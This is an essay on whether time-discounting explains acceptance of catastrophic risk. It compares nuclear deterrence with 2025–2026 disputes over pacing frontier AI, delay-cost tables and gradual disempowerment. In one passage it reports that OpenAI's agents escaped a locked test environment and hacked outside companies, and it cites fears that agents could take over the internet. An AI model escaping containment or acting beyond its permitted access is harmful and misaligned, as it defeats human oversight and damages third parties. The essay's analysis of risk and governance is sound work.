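Rivalry is easier to see in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to develop it, and most of its members said the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. By most accounts, Truman's final meeting on the bomb in January 1950 lasted only a few minutes. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build one, and decided to go ahead when his advisers said it could. A president who cared equally about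 every later generation might have done the same if he believed a Soviet monopoly would be worse for all of them.

### A century of deterrence

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. He assumed that one in three of these events would lead to a crisis, that 10–50% of crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10–50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%. The estimate depends heavily on judgement, since no crisis has ever led to full-scale nuclear war, and it leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm.

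A 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to a 39% chance over a hundred years, and a 0.02% yearly risk adds up to a 2% chance. If a war would be equally bad whenever it happened, discounting at 3% a year removes about two-thirds of the expected loss in either case, and discounting at 1% removes a little over a third.

A third of the loss is still a large loss. On Hellman's higher figure, the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years is 12%, and most people now alive would still be alive then. Someone who cared nothing for later generations would therefore have ample reason to worry, just as the selfish people in Jones's calculations had reason to spend heavily on AI safety.

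Discounting may not affect whether keeping nuclear weapons is worth the risk. Their defenders say that deterrence prevents large conventional wars. If it prevents one war every fifty years on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's people, it saves an average of 0.06% of the population a year. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, or over 60% of humanity, mostly because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The average yearly loss from such a war would be about 0.3% of the population on Hellman's higher figure and 0.012% on his lower one.

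On the higher figure, the weapons take about five times as many lives as they save, and on the lower figure they save about five times as many as they take. The discount rate does not affect either result, because the wars that deterrence prevents would happen in the same years as the wars it risks. The rate would matter only if a nuclear war did damage that a conventional war could not, such as causing extinction. People who disagree about deterrence may therefore agree about ρ and disagree only about how likely deterrence is to fail.

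Ignorance also mattered for much of the Cold War. The main studies of nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause, appeared only in 1983, after the two superpowers had already built tens of thousands of warheads. Most of the deaths in Xia's calculation would be in countries that took no part in the war. A government that counts only its own citizens would ignore those deaths even if they occurred the following year.

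New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Such a treaty starts to reduce danger as soon as it takes effect, so impatience is a poor explanation for why the two governments let it lapse. They were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, and the United States wanted limits on China, which was expanding its own arsenal and had refused to join the talks.

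## Decisions about AI

Many of the people who build advanced AI have said publicly that it could kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building more powerful systems. Their leaders know about the danger, so their decisions are a good test of whether discounting leads people to accept catastrophic risks.

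### What AI leaders have said

At a conference in June 2015, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This is one of the oldest remarks of its kind and the one that sounds most like discounting. Taken literally, it describes the bargain in the toy case, with benefits first and extinction later. He seems to have meant it as a joke. He had given a more serious reason for building AI that May, in an email to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

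Musk has come closer to accepting the risk for the sake of something in his own lifetime. When he launched a new version of his chatbot Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone who reasons this way values an experience that people born later cannot share, which is closer to self-interest than to a yearly discount on welfare. But Musk also expressed optimism, and a month earlier he had said that AI was coming whether he took part or not. It is impossible to tell how much each attitude influenced his decision to build AI.

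Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, often mentions benefits to people alive today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These experiences give him a personal reason to dislike delay, but he called for slower development in the same essay and did not offer the cures as compensation for a later disaster.

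Two beliefs explain Amodei's decision to build AI better than discounting does. He thinks that if careful companies refused to build it, authoritarian governments might get it first. He also thinks developers can control the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Anyone who believed this could build AI without discounting future welfare at all (ρ = 0). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this claim about the risks more than he argues for it.

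Leaders also cite the distant future as a reason to build AI. In a 2023 plan, OpenAI said it wanted very capable AI to help humanity flourish as much as possible in the universe. In some models by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, a more patient planner accepts a greater immediate risk because later generations would gain so much. A leader who accepts a large risk may therefore care a great deal about those generations.

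Governments have mostly talked about competition. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July, the Trump administration published a plan that described a race for global dominance in AI. Neither the speech nor the plan included an argument that harms matter less because they are distant.

Few people would admit in public to caring little about their descendants, so statements like these are limited evidence of how much they care. The actions of the companies and the government in 2026 are better evidence.

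### The dispute over pacing

In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that AI systems that help build better AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Mowshowitz reproduces the text and an endorsement from OpenAI in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

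*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment that summer and hacked into at least two outside companies. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

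Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws had followed.

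David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, opposed the campaign from the start. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block training. Sacks called it "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that they would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

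Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. On 18 November, just before the company first sold shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The statement also said the company had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. Its signatories disagreed about how fast AI should advance. They included the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress.

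Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and he proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

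These measures would gain much less time than the year or two he had hoped for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay and researchers can still use existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126 days.

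### What delay costs, and whom

Amodei worries that delay would make patients wait longer for cures and could let authoritarian governments catch up. Sacks is more concerned about the cost of regulation to start-ups and the businesses that use small models. The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. The harms they describe would mainly affect people who are already alive.

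The table shows how large the losses from delay could be. It assumes that powerful AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which greatly exaggerates these losses. About 170,000 people die each day, out of a population of roughly 8.3 billion. The last column shows how much a delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone to save as many people now alive as would die during the delay.

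| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in risk that makes up for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | About 425,000 | 0.005 percentage points |
| 14-day wait before research use | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait before research use | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Two extra years for safety research | 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points |

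In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. That includes outcomes short of extinction, but if the chance of extinction were even 5%, a two-year delay that cut that chance by a third would save more existing people, in expectation, than would die because of it. So even someone who gave later generations no weight would have reason to want the delay.

The balance of risks and benefits from delaying AI differs from person to person. Someone of about 80, with a 5% chance of dying each year, has nearly a 10% chance of dying during a two-year delay, compared with about 0.2% for a 20-year-old. Later generations lose almost nothing by waiting and may exist only because of the delay, so ignoring their welfare weakens the case for waiting.

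### What each explanation predicts

If discounting explained the pace of AI development, companies would resist slowing down even if all their rivals agreed to slow down too. The other explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Discounting | Leaders oppose even a coordinated delay, and neglect distant harms more than near ones |
| Rivalry | Leaders refuse to slow down much alone, but support limits that bind everyone |
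| Private gains, shared losses | Companies accept risks to other people and oppose rules that reduce their own profits |
| Disagreement about the risk | People who think the danger is small oppose a delay, and those who think it is large support one |
| Short horizons | Governments respond to visible harm and spend little on preventing it |

Rivalry is the explanation that best fits the companies' behaviour. Their leaders asked for limits on the whole industry, while the delay Anthropic adopted alone was only six weeks. Amodei called even this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than a year.

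Rivalry can also lead a company to race even if it cares equally about every generation. Suppose a company thinks that its AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction if the company hurries, and a 5% chance if it waits two years. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that a rival finishes first. If the rival's AI is also 10% likely to cause extinction, waiting lowers the total risk by only one percentage point, to 9%. If the rival's risk is above 11.25%, waiting makes extinction more likely. In that case, a company that wants to protect future generations should hurry, even if it doesn't discount their welfare at all. This reasoning is sound only if the company really is more careful than its rival, and every company has a motive to believe that it is.

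The threat from China may also be a weaker reason to hurry than it seems. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because the American models available for Chinese companies to learn from or steal would be less capable. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei himself thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research and development and then a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

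Private gains probably matter too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the pace of AI development on companies competing for customers and investment, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to Quartz, Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". A company that profits from AI does not pay for all the harm it does, which is why the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopted a dangerous technology too early. This explains why companies would risk cyberattacks and unemployment better than it explains why they would risk extinction, which would kill their owners too.

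Private gains include glory as well as money. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than profit does. Someone who wants the glory of building the first superintelligence must build it before anyone else, so they would dislike delay even if they cared about the distant future. Häggström infers this motive largely from the heroic tone of Amodei's writing, which is weak evidence.

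Companies that cared only about profit might still support regulation that hurt their smaller competitors, as Sacks suspects. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. But sincere people can still propose rules that happen to suit their own company, and Sacks's point about fixed costs does not depend on anyone's motives.

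The two sides have disagreed more clearly about the size of the risk than about later generations. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy in September. Someone who thinks this will see little benefit in a delay at any discount rate. By contrast, state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

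### Voters and investors

The best evidence on how far ahead voters look comes from floods and storms. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Even so, the government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparation.

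Impatience alone is an unlikely explanation. If the whole $15 arrived ten years after the dollar was spent, a voter would have to discount it at more than 31% a year to think the dollar badly spent. Voters may instead reward what they notice, such as a cheque that arrives after a flood, and overlook spending that kept a flood from reaching their homes.

A president who prevents an AI disaster may get little credit for it. The American government has acted quickly on visible dangers but has done much less about those that have not yet appeared. After Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model could find and exploit serious security flaws, the Trump administration became a gatekeeper, and in June it forced the company's best models off the market for twenty days. Shortly before the November elections, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians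 saw AI leaders as a growing political liability.

The date of the next election matters less for AI than for nuclear waste. The attack that Amodei feared within 6–12 months would come before the 2028 presidential election, so even a president who cared only about the current term would have reason to prevent it. Healy and Malhotra's result is more relevant, because voters may fail to reward prevention even when the disaster would have come soon. But floods are familiar, and voters may respond differently to a danger they have never experienced.

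Investors may also have long horizons. Someone who plans to sell a share next year still cares about later profits, because they affect the sale price. But investors have a strong reason to want AI developed quickly. A 10% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of a company's future profits by about a tenth. If falling behind its rivals would halve those profits, its shareholders would prefer the 10% risk, even without discounting.

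### A disaster within ten years

Even at a ρ of 3%, a death ten years away keeps about three-quarters of its weight. A planner would need a ρ of about 69% to halve the weight of a death one year away. Discounting can hardly make leaders ignore the deaths from a catastrophe they expect within a decade, which would probably kill them too.

Discounting can still influence the decision, because extinction also destroys the welfare of later centuries. Suppose AI would double everyone's welfare for ever but has a probability p of killing everyone on the day of its launch. Waiting d years is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than

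(e^(ρd) − 1) × (½ − p)

With p at 10%, the risk has to fall by 0.08 percentage points to justify a two-year delay when ρ is 0.1%, by 0.8 points when it is 1%, and by 2.5 points when it is 3%. A planner who discounts at 3% therefore requires about thirty times as large a reduction as one who discounts at 0.1%. But if two years of research halved the risk to 5%, only a planner who discounted at more than 5.9% a year would refuse the delay. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, planners with almost any ordinary discount rate should want the delay, provided everyone delayed together.

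If timelines are short, discounting therefore explains little about decisions to launch AI. It could still explain the choices of people who think that waiting would barely reduce the risk. For example, if waiting two years would lower the risk only from 10% to 9%, a planner with ρ at 3% would launch AI now, while a planner with ρ at 0.1% would wait.

### Slow loss of control

Discounting more plausibly explains why people accept risks that take generations to develop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such risk, which could arise without any AI trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people may slowly lose their influence over these institutions, until they can no longer regain it.

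Suppose AI doubles welfare immediately, but people lose control of it in year T and life after that is worth nothing. By the toy case's calculation, a planner with ρ at 3% adopts the AI if T is more than about 23 years. The threshold rises to about 69 years at 1% and 693 years at 0.1%. If control lasted a century, the first two planners would adopt the AI and the third would refuse it. Nearly everyone alive today would then enjoy the benefits and die before the loss, so self-interest would not protect later generations as it does when the disaster is near.

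Risks that accumulate after an AI model is released are similar. VandeHei and Allen mention the danger from models that anyone can download and modify, since users could remove most of the safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so each release may add a little to the yearly risk for as long as people can use them. If the added danger never faded, it would behave like the permanent waste in the simplified pollution model, where tripling ρ raised the acceptable danger ninefold. But better defences might make old models harmless, and discounting would then matter much less.

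OpenAI's leaders have acknowledged the slower danger. Altman told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If a company exceeded such a limit while expecting people to lose control only after its current leaders had died, that would be much stronger evidence of discounting than Altman's joke about great companies.
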